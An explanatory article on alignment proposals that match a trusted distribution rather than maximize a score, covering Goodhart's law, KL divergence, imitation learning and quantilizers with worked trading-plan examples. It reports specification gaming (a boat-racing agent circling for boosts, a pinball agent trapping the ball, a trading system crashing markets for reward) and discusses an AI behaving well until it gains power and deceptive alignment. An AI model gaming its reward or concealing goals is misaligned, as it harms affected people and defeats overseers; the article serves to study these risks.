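# Distribution matching versus maximization in AI alignment proposals

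## What it means to match a distribution instead of maximizing a score

In machine learning, designers usually specify a task by defining a score and training a system to maximize it. In distribution matching, they instead describe a pattern of behaviour, with a probability for each thing the system might do, and train the system to reproduce that pattern. This interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers want, because a system can often raise its score in ways that nobody wanted. Several alignment proposals therefore give up some or all of the maximizing and keep the system close to behaviour that people already trust.

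A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or text a system may produce. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The base distribution is the reference behaviour that a method keeps the system near, such as a pretrained language model (one trained only to predict text) or a record of what people did in the same situation. The trusted policy is the real source of acceptable behaviour, in this case those people, and the base distribution may only approximate it. The proxy reward is the score that the designers give the system, and the true utility is what they actually want.

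*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines the true utility as the sum of an explicit reward, which the system receives, and an implicit reward, which the designers never wrote down. In one example, a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners got its highest score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never completed the race. Completing the race was part of the implicit reward.

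### Five plans

One invented example can illustrate all the proposals. *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, describes a system meant to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose this system has five possible plans. The base probabilities are the rates at which human traders would choose each plan, and the proxy reward is the money made. Plan E makes the most money by crashing the market.

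| Plan | Base probability | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.049 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.001 | 10 | −100 |

Maximization means choosing the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The maximizer always picks plan E, which has a proxy reward of 10 and a true utility of −100. A system that samples from the base distribution gets an expected true utility of 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.049 × 4 − 0.001 × 100, or about 1.65. This is less than the 4 it would get by always picking plan D, but over 100 points more than the maximizer gets.

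The proxy is exactly right for four of the five plans, and the traders choose those four 99.9% of the time. A designer who checked the proxy against 100 plans drawn from the base distribution would have about a 90% chance of never drawing plan E and finding no errors.

### Why a maximizer ends up on one output

A policy's expected reward is the average of its outputs' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so it cannot exceed the reward of the best output. Suppose plan E has a proxy reward of 10 and plan D has a proxy reward of 4. A policy that chooses E with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.2 has an expected proxy reward of 8.8, and always choosing E raises it to 10. In general, moving probability from a lower-scoring output to the best one raises the average, so the optimal policy always produces the same output.

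A language model that fully maximized its reward would produce only one text, or a handful if several tied for the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In practice, samples become less fluent and more repetitive, and they list reports of this in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They also point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would still assign all its probability to the single best text.

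Collapse and a bad proxy are therefore separate problems, though they often occur together. If plan E had a true utility of 10, always choosing it would be the right decision, and the loss of variety would do no harm. The harm in the table comes from plan E's true utility of −100. Much of the work on language models aimed to prevent collapse, while the safety arguments are mostly about bad proxies, so evidence that a method preserves variety is not by itself evidence that it avoids plan E.

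### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Alignment researchers use "Goodhart's law" for what happens when a system optimizes a proxy instead of the real goal, and "overoptimization" for the stage at which proxy reward keeps rising while true utility falls. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* separates four mechanisms behind the law and illustrates each with an example about height and basketball. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later defined them more formally. Staying near a base distribution helps much more with some of these mechanisms than with others.

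Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so the candidate with the highest score probably has both high quality and a lucky error. For example, height is a proxy for basketball ability, but a random seven-footer will likely disappoint as a player. The highest-scoring option is still the best bet, and a system that holds back out of caution only loses value. However, this depends on how the noise is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that the effect is very weak when the errors follow a normal distribution. When the errors have a heavy (power-law) tail, thicker than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and a system would do better to stop short of the top.

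Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but does not cause it. For example, someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example for language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned reward comes to favor length, and optimization then yields longer answers that are no better. Staying close to a base distribution limits how long the answers can get, but it does not make the extra length useful. The proper remedy is to work out the causal relationship between the proxy and the goal.

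The table of five plans is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy tracks the goal well over the ordinary range but optimization pushes the system out of that range. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that misread the wind when it blows harder than their design allows. Garrabrant also gives an abstract example in which proxy and goal are correlated across a cloud of points, the cloud is cut off at some distance from its centre, and we pick the point with the highest proxy value from larger and larger samples. At first the chosen point improves on both proxy and goal. Eventually the search reaches the edge of the cloud, and the shape of the edge determines which point is chosen, regardless of the correlation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find this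 form especially worrying because the proxy may look sound under weak optimization and then fail suddenly. They also remark that typical outputs avoid the problem, which is the main reason to think that staying near a base distribution makes a system safer. Garrabrant names quantilization and regularization (a penalty on straying too far) as remedies for this form but not for the other three.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that knows the proxy and exploits it. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. The agent can also be the AI system itself, if it behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Staying close to the reference distribution helps somewhat, though incidentally, because an adversary can rig a few extreme cases more easily than all of them. But it wouldn't stop an adversary that used ordinary-looking behaviour.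 Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected no adversarial Goodhart in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and they warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If that is right, staying close to a base distribution defends against the extremal form, but success there is little evidence of protection against the adversarial form.

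### Measuring closeness

"Near the base distribution" needs a measure, and the usual one is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For distributions p and q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and otherwise positive. A policy that always chooses plan E is ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats, from the base distribution, because it makes E a thousand times more likely than the traders do. That factor of a thousand is the density ratio, a second and stricter way to measure distance.

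The order of the two distributions matters. Take two outcomes, heads and tails, a target of 0.5 and 0.5, and a policy of 0.9 and 0.1. The forward KL runs from target to policy:

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.

The reverse KL runs from policy to target:

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

The gap widens when either the policy or the target gives an outcome zero probability. If the policy never produces tails, the forward KL is infinite, while the reverse KL is only ln 2, about 0.69. If the target rules out tails and the policy still gives it 0.1, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL is only 0.11. Forward KL thus penalizes a policy for leaving out outcomes the target contains, and reverse KL penalizes it for producing outcomes the target excludes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes a practical case in which the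 target consists of a language model's own correct answers, kept in their original proportions. Any ordinary language model gives every wrong answer some probability, so its reverse KL to this target is infinite and cannot be used as a training objective, whereas the forward KL does not have this problem.

Both directions of KL are common in training. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains that fitting a model to demonstrations minimizes forward KL, while maximizing reward with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL to a target tilted towards reward. If the model can represent the target exactly, both directions have the same optimum. If it cannot, minimizing forward KL typically spreads the policy over everything the target covers, while minimizing reverse KL often concentrates it on one part, according to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly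 equal distributions* (2026). This rule of thumb describes how the policy fits a given target, not whether the target itself is broad or safe.

### Two paradigms and the ground between them

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) named the two approaches Reward Maximization and Distribution Matching. In Reward Maximization, each output receives a score and training raises the average score. In Distribution Matching, the designer first specifies a target distribution that contains the desired preferences, then trains the policy to approximate it. Distribution Matching can express demands about a collection of outputs that Reward Maximization cannot. For example, a designer may want half of all generated biographies to be about women, which no score for a single biography can capture. In a later thesis, *Aligning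 language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls distribution matching strictly more general, with the standard method of training on human feedback as a special case.

Matching a distribution can be nearly the same as maximizing a score, depending on the target. A common target multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β a positive number, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The KL penalty implies the same target. When β is very large, the multipliers are all close to one and the target is close to the base distribution. As β shrinks, the target increasingly favours outputs with high reward. If two outputs are equally likely under the base distribution and differ by one point of reward, the odds in favour of the one with the higher reward are about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen,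 Prakash and colleagues (2026) use as an example in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the target is in effect a single output. They conclude that collapse often results from matching the target correctly rather than from a failure of training.

As β approaches zero, the base distribution affects the target only among answers tied for the highest reward. Dymetman shows that when many answers are equally correct, the target keeps them in their base proportions, whereas pure maximization scores that mixture and repetition of one correct answer equally. No other plan ties with Plan E, so a target tilted far enough towards proxy reward concentrates on it, just as the maximizer does. Matching and maximizing therefore differ in degree, and any safety has to come from the choice of target.

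Imitation learning is at the copying end of the scale because it fits the policy to demonstrations and uses no reward. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy reward. At q = 1 it simply copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it moves towards choosing the best-scoring available plan. Satisficing accepts any plan that clears a threshold, including a maximizer's plan, so it has no fixed place on the scale. KL-penalized fine-tuning trades reward against distance from the base distribution and can fall almost anywhere between copying and maximizing, depending on β. Distributional policy gradients train a model towards a target that the designers specify explicitly, so their place on the scale depends on that target.

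## Imitation learning: copying a trusted demonstrator

In imitation learning, the trusted policy is the demonstrator, usually a person, and the designers hope that a close enough copy will behave as acceptably as the original. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that imitation was already a dominant way to train machine learning systems, although few researchers described their work that way. For example, object recognition systems copy human labellers, and translation systems copy human translators.

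### Behavioural cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. The designers first record demonstrations, each of which lists the situations the demonstrator faced and the action taken in each. They then choose a class of candidate policies, such as every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Finally, they search for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest log loss:

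loss(π) = − Σ ln π(a | s),

where the sum runs over every recorded situation s and action a. An action to which the policy gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

Minimizing this loss is a form of distribution matching. Write π* for the demonstrator's policy. With enough demonstrations, the average loss in a given situation approaches

− Σ π*(a | s) ln π(a | s) = entropy of π* + KL(π* ‖ π).

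The entropy measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is, so training can reduce only the second term, the forward KL from demonstrator to policy. The same holds for whole episodes, because the log probability of a sequence of actions is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps.

Language models learn this way during pretraining. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning, so results about behavioural cloning in robotics and driving often carry over to text.

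### Errors that compound

A cloned policy learns from the situations its demonstrator reached, but its own actions can lead it into others. For example, a cloned driver may drift slightly towards the edge of the road, where the human driver never went. The data contain no example of how to get back, so a second mistake is more likely than the first was.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that an imitation policy's loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and each bad step costs at most 1. Over T steps, its chance of making at least one mistake is about Tε, and after the first it may get every remaining step wrong. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T²ε, and in some tasks it does grow this fast. With 100 steps and an error rate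 of 0.001, that is at most 10 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if the errors did not compound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The designers train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it act. They record the situations it gets into, ask the demonstrator what to do in each, add the answers to the data and train again. After several rounds, the data include situations at the edge of the road. The extra loss is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than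 before.

DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. It gathers data by letting a half-trained policy make mistakes, which is fine in a video game but not in a task where one mistake is a disaster. On-policy distillation applies much the same idea to language models. A student model writes the text, and a stronger teacher model supplies the probabilities the student should have given each token.

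### What log loss changes

The quadratic bound comes from an analysis that counts wrong steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed log loss instead and found that cloning does much better than its reputation. They assume that the class of candidate policies contains the demonstrator and that total reward in an episode lies between 0 and R. If the demonstrator is also deterministic, always acting the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

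8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. The proof compares whole episodes. Until their first disagreement, the imitator and the demonstrator pass through the same situations, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. Log loss keeps that chance low because it fits the distribution of whole episodes.

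The result holds best for policies that use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Otherwise, the number of candidate policies grows with the length of the task. If every step can earn reward, R also grows with length, and the shortfall grows linearly. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the shortfall once rewards were on a common scale. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear.

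Human demonstrators are rarely deterministic. When the demonstrator is stochastic and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, even for methods that query the demonstrator. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the rates in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*. Halving the error takes about twice as many demonstrations from a deterministic demonstrator, but up to four times as many from a stochastic one. They study adversarial imitation, in which the system learns a reward that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from its own and then trains on that reward. They obtain the faster rate even for stochastic demonstrators, but for a modified objective that includes penalties, not for the plain shortfall in reward.

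The larger assumption is that some candidate policy matches the demonstrator exactly. It fails if the model is too small, or if the demonstrator could see something that the imitator cannot. Rohatgi and colleagues show that error then depends on length again. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. In their example, the best candidate is within ε² of the demonstrator, but next-token prediction selects one whose error is of order ε² times the number of tokens. If ε² is 0.001, a thousand tokens are enough to make the guarantee worthless. Another estimator avoids the problem in theory but is impractical to compute. In the worst case, error grows at least linearly with length for any objective that adds up a loss for each step, including those of online methods like DAgger. Larger models should reduce the problem, since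 they can represent more demonstrators, but nobody can verify that any setting of a network's parameters would model a person exactly.

### Would the imitator do only what the demonstrator would do?

The safety claim for imitation is that a copycat system "never does anything you wouldn't do", as Christiano puts it in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. It will not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. This holds if the copy is perfect, but training only approximates the user's behavior.

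Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action. The imitator takes it in a fraction p of episodes and otherwise behaves exactly like the demonstrator. Each episode that the demonstrator might produce then has 1 − p times its proper probability under the imitator, so

KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) = ln( 1 / (1 − p) ).

If this KL is 0.02 nats for the whole episode, p is 1 − exp(−0.02), or about 2%. An imitator that close to its demonstrator may do something the demonstrator would never do in one episode out of fifty. The reverse KL would be infinite, but cloning does not minimize it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use the same construction in a proof in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. They warn that a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many hypotheses about the demonstrator, reliably keeps only the forward KL small, and that later reward training can exploit the remaining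 difference between imitator and demonstrator.

Whether 2% is acceptable depends on the action. Suppose the human traders choose among the five trading plans from the previous section but never choose plan E, which crashes the market. Their expected true utility is about 1.75. An imitator that copies them but chooses plan E 2% of the time has an expected true utility of about −0.27, so a very small divergence removes all the value of the trading.

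More demonstrations reduce p, but the guarantee improves slowly. The analysis by Foster and colleagues implies that p is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. With only a thousand candidate policies (|Π| = 1,000) and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), guaranteeing that p is below one in a million takes about 23 million demonstrations. A real imitator may do far better than its guarantee, but a neural network has far more than a thousand possible settings.

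### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that tries to avoid such actions from the start. They also dropped the assumption, common in earlier theory, that the environment restarts after each episode. Restarts let an agent learn from mistakes that would otherwise be permanent, such as wrecking its only car.

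The imitator begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it considers only the leading candidates. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all candidates ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it. These minimums add up to less than one whenever the leading candidates disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action instead.

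For example, suppose one leading candidate gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator goes left with probability 0.7, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.2.

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the leading candidates, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's probability of taking it. An action that the demonstrator never takes therefore has probability zero, whereas a close clone might give it 2%. The true model stays among the leading candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. A smaller α raises this bound, but it also keeps more candidates in the leading set, so their predictions differ more and the imitator asks more questions.

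An imitator that always asked would be safe and useless, so the theory also has to limit the questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Because this sum is finite, the imitator cannot keep asking 10% of the time, which would add 0.001 to the sum at every step. It may still ask forever at a falling rate. For instance, if θ fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the total number of questions would grow without limit while the sum of the cubes stayed finite.

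Two further results hold over long periods if the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. First, the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator, the direction that cloning neglects, grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so its average per step approaches zero. Second, any bad event that would be rare enough with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge.

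The second bound is more useful in principle than in practice, because it shrinks only with the logarithm of the event's probability. With two actions, α = 0.01 and w = 0.1, it falls below 1 for even a single step only when the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about 10⁻³⁴⁵. The rule for choosing actions gives a better limit over short periods. At any one step, the imitator, including its requests for help, makes an action at most twice as likely as the demonstrator would, but these factors can multiply over many steps.

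Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. If the candidates start with equal weights, the theorem allows a sum of cubes of around 10⁵⁰, so the method did far better than its guarantee in this case.

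The true demonstrator has to be on the list, and the designers have to guess its prior weight to set α. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and say that the first condition is often infeasible. The exact method is intractable for realistic models. It also assumes that a person is available to answer and that there is time to wait, which may not be true for a car approaching a junction.

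### Pretrained language models as predictors

A pretrained language model imitates everyone whose writing is in its training data, including people nobody would want to copy, rather than a single trusted demonstrator. The prompt largely determines whom it imitates at a given moment.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues propose using this deliberately. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will record, with the process that collects text from the internet as the "camera". Given a prompt, the model predicts what would follow if that text existed. For example, someone might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. To predict those results well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have done during that year.

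Their case for safety is that a pure predictor chooses each output because it is likely, not because of its consequences. It would not seize computers to improve its predictions, although it might predict an agent that would. They also expect training to instil a simple objective like prediction more reliably than a complicated one. This case depends on the model being a predictor, and they say it could instead be, for example, a loose collection of heuristics or a deceptive agent that seeks power.

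The main risk they identify is that the model will predict the output of other AI systems, perhaps without anyone noticing. If a prompt calls for research better than any human has produced, the model may assign the highest probability to an AI author. If that AI would be malicious, predicting its output more accurately is more dangerous. They suggest writing prompts that point firmly to human authors. But a prompt can specify only what the model would observe, such as a web address or a byline, and these can be false. They still consider the approach the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

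Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are more optimistic. They examine six published arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each is mistaken. One argument, deceptive alignment, is that a model might behave well in training while pursuing a different goal. Their conclusion is compatible with the warning about AI authors because it concerns systems that imitate humans, and not all text on the internet is written by humans.

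### When a closer copy is not a better one

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano himself objects that machines and people have different abilities, so an exact copy is often impossible and the closest one may be useless. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person.

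The robot can never reproduce the person's fast success, so the forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does and gives no guidance. The reverse KL is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot fails every time, the reverse KL is only ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, so by this measure constant failure is the best imitation. The designers want slow success, but that breaks the rule that the robot should never do what the person wouldn't. Christiano thought the most sensible response was to go back to maximization, for instance by having people rate how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour and maximizing the rating. But he still hoped to repair direct imitation, to avoid the problems of maximization.

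In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) also argue that matching is often the wrong aim, but for statistical reasons. A maths problem can have millions of correct solutions if differences in wording count, and a user needs only one. Learning how often a particular expert would write each solution is much harder than learning what makes a solution correct. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each, and the expert chooses evenly among some of the correct answers to each question. The expert could then behave in 7¹⁰ (about 280 million) ways, all of them correct.

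They therefore assume that the true reward function belongs to a small known class and assume nothing about the expert's style. Minimizing log loss can then fail to learn. They give an algorithm that succeeds, and when the expert is always correct, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of possible reward functions.

This is a good argument for maths and coding problems, where a correct answer that the expert would never have written does no harm. It is weaker where the demonstrations convey caution that nobody has written down. If none of the possible reward functions accounts for market crashes, a learner that needs only a "correct" trade can choose plan E, even if every trader in the data avoided it. The learner's designers have to trust their list of reward functions as an imitator's designers trust the demonstrator.

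### Is there a ceiling on what imitation can learn?

People are bad at some of the tasks designers want to automate, so Christiano suggested imitating a person who has help from an AI system, then using the new imitator to help produce the next demonstrations. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation has a harder limit, because it can copy what people know but not their ability to keep learning and invent new fields.

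Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to imitate another program while that program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch. The other program improves by changing its weights over a million steps. The transformer's own weights are fixed once its training ends, so it would have to reproduce all that learning in its temporary activations, which Byrnes thinks is impossible.

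In a second thought experiment, a language model whose training data contain no trace of linear algebra is given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because every sentence relies on concepts missing from its weights, and it has to make sense of them afresh for each token it writes. A human student would spend weeks on the books and come to understand them as her brain changed. Byrnes says nobody has run this experiment.

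In the most detailed reply, a critic argues that a model can write notes to itself. Once it has written a good explanation of a matrix, it can build on that explanation to reach harder ideas. Byrnes answers that the notes are just a longer textbook, which the model still has to understand with the same weights. The critic agrees that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thinks reinforcement learning might teach models to write explanations they could use. The critic also doubts that automating AI research would require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

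Another commenter accepted the limit but attributed it to the transformer architecture rather than to imitation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps per token. A network with suitable lasting memory might be able to imitate a learning process. If so, changing the architecture would change the limit.

A third reply cited experiments in which transformers imitated the learning histories of other agents and then seemed to learn new tasks. Byrnes asked whether any of these transformers had beaten the best score in their training data in the same environment, as the original agent would have done with more practice. The commenter had offered one graph as evidence that they had, but conceded that it did not show this. Byrnes proposed cutting off the training data before the original agent finishes improving, which would test the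 question fairly directly.

Byrnes also cited an impression among mathematicians that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics, but they learned through reinforcement as well as imitation, so their success is weak evidence about how far imitation alone could go. It does suggest that developers who reach the limits of imitation will add other kinds of training, and a trustworthy demonstrator doesn't guarantee that a system will learn trustworthy behavior from those.

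## Quantilizers: sampling from the better part of trusted behaviour

A quantilizer adds limited optimization to imitation. Like an imitator, it samples actions from a base distribution of trusted behaviour, but only from the part that scores better on a proxy reward. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015, and MIRI described it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A system meant to reduce cancer rates, for example, could score well by spreading some other fatal illness. Doctors would hardly ever choose that plan, so a quantilizer based on their choices would rarely choose it either.

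### The algorithm

To build a quantilizer, designers choose a fraction q and a base distribution, such as the rates at which people take each action. The system ranks the possible actions by expected proxy reward and works down from the best until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action takes the total past q, the system counts only the part of that action's probability that fits. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

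If b(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is b(a)/q for every action above the cut-off and zero for every action below it. The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

Of the five trading plans, E and D have the highest proxy rewards. At q = 0.1, their base probabilities of 0.001 and 0.049 fill half of the top tenth, and plan C fills the other half. The quantilizer therefore chooses E with probability 0.01, D with probability 0.49 and C with probability 0.5. Its expected true utility is −1 + 1.96 + 1.5 = 2.46, compared with about 1.65 for the traders. At q = 0.01, it chooses E with probability 0.1, and its expected true utility falls to −6.4.

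| q | Expected proxy reward | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1.76 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.2 | 3.28 | 2.73 |
| 0.1 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| 0.05 | 4.12 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | −6.40 |
| 0.001 (always plan E) | 10.00 | −100.00 |

In this example, proxy reward keeps rising as q shrinks, but true utility peaks at q = 0.2. Below about q = 0.044, the designers would get more true utility by simply copying the traders.

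### Why the hidden cost stays bounded

The hidden cost of an action is the amount by which its proxy reward overstates its true utility. Only plan E has a hidden cost, which is 110 points. The traders choose E once in a thousand decisions, so their expected hidden cost is 0.11 points per decision. The quantilizer's is 1.1 points at q = 0.1 and 11 points at q = 0.01, or 10 and 100 times the traders'.

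Taylor proved that these multiples are the worst possible. The quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability. If the hidden cost c(a) is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (b(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ b(a) · c(a).

The designers need to know only that the people they trust do little hidden harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

Taylor also proved that no policy gets more proxy reward than a quantilizer while keeping the expected hidden cost to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs turn out to be. All the cost might fall on a single action, so a policy that meets this cap can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward within that limit because it raises the probability of the action with the highest proxy reward as far as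 allowed, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

This gives a way to choose q. If the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. A designer who knew that k was 0.11 could calculate this guarantee for each q and would choose q = 0.2, without knowing that plan E was the dangerous one. If the designer knew only that k was below 1, plain imitation would have the best guarantee.

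In practice, k is hard to find. A designer who checks 100 of the traders' plans has about a 90% chance of never seeing plan E. If the designer then assumes k is zero, the formula gives the smallest possible q, and the system always crashes the market.

### When the proxy also misses benefits

Taylor's proof assumes that the proxy may overstate true utility but never understates it. Carey drops that assumption. True utility is again the explicit reward plus an implicit reward, which Carey assumes averages at least −k over the demonstrations. Carey then looks for the strategy that does best against the worst implicit reward that satisfies this bound. The best strategy depends on what else the designers know about the implicit reward.

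If the implicit reward can never exceed some number c (zero or more), a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its expected true utility is at least

expected proxy reward − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

When c = 0, this is Taylor's bound. Otherwise, the last term can be large. Suppose 90% of demonstrations have a hidden benefit of 1 point, while the other 10% have a hidden harm of 9 points and the highest proxy rewards. The benefits and harms cancel, so k is zero and imitation loses nothing. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples only from the harmful 10% and loses 9 points every time. MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. This could be common if ordinary decisions have large long-run effects that nobody foresees.

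If the implicit reward can't fall below −c but has no upper limit, a maximizer is guaranteed at least the highest available proxy reward minus c, and an imitator at least the demonstrators' average proxy reward minus k. Carey's proof implies that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. A quantilizer gives up some proxy reward to avoid disasters that the designers have already ruled out, and it may also exclude actions with hidden benefits. In the trading example, if no plan could be more than 5 points worse than its score, always choosing plan E would guarantee at least 5 points.

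If hidden costs and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. If the first has an enormous hidden cost and the second an enormous hidden benefit, the two can cancel out in the demonstrations but leave the policy with a large net cost. Even a quantilizer with q = 0.99 can fail this way.

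The assumption that favours quantilizers probably holds for some narrow tasks. A delivery robot might do far more harm than its score reflects, for example by injuring someone, but a single delivery is unlikely to do far more good than its score reflects. The assumption is much harder to defend for a system with broad autonomy, because its actions could have very large effects, good or bad.

### Tests in three simulated games

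Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy reward that differed from the true reward. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked human demonstrations by proxy reward and applied behavioural cloning to the top fraction q. Carey compared the quantilizers with a policy cloned from all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning system that maximized the proxy.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
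|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey gives the Hopper total as 3,835, although the counts for its two demonstrators add up to 3,735.

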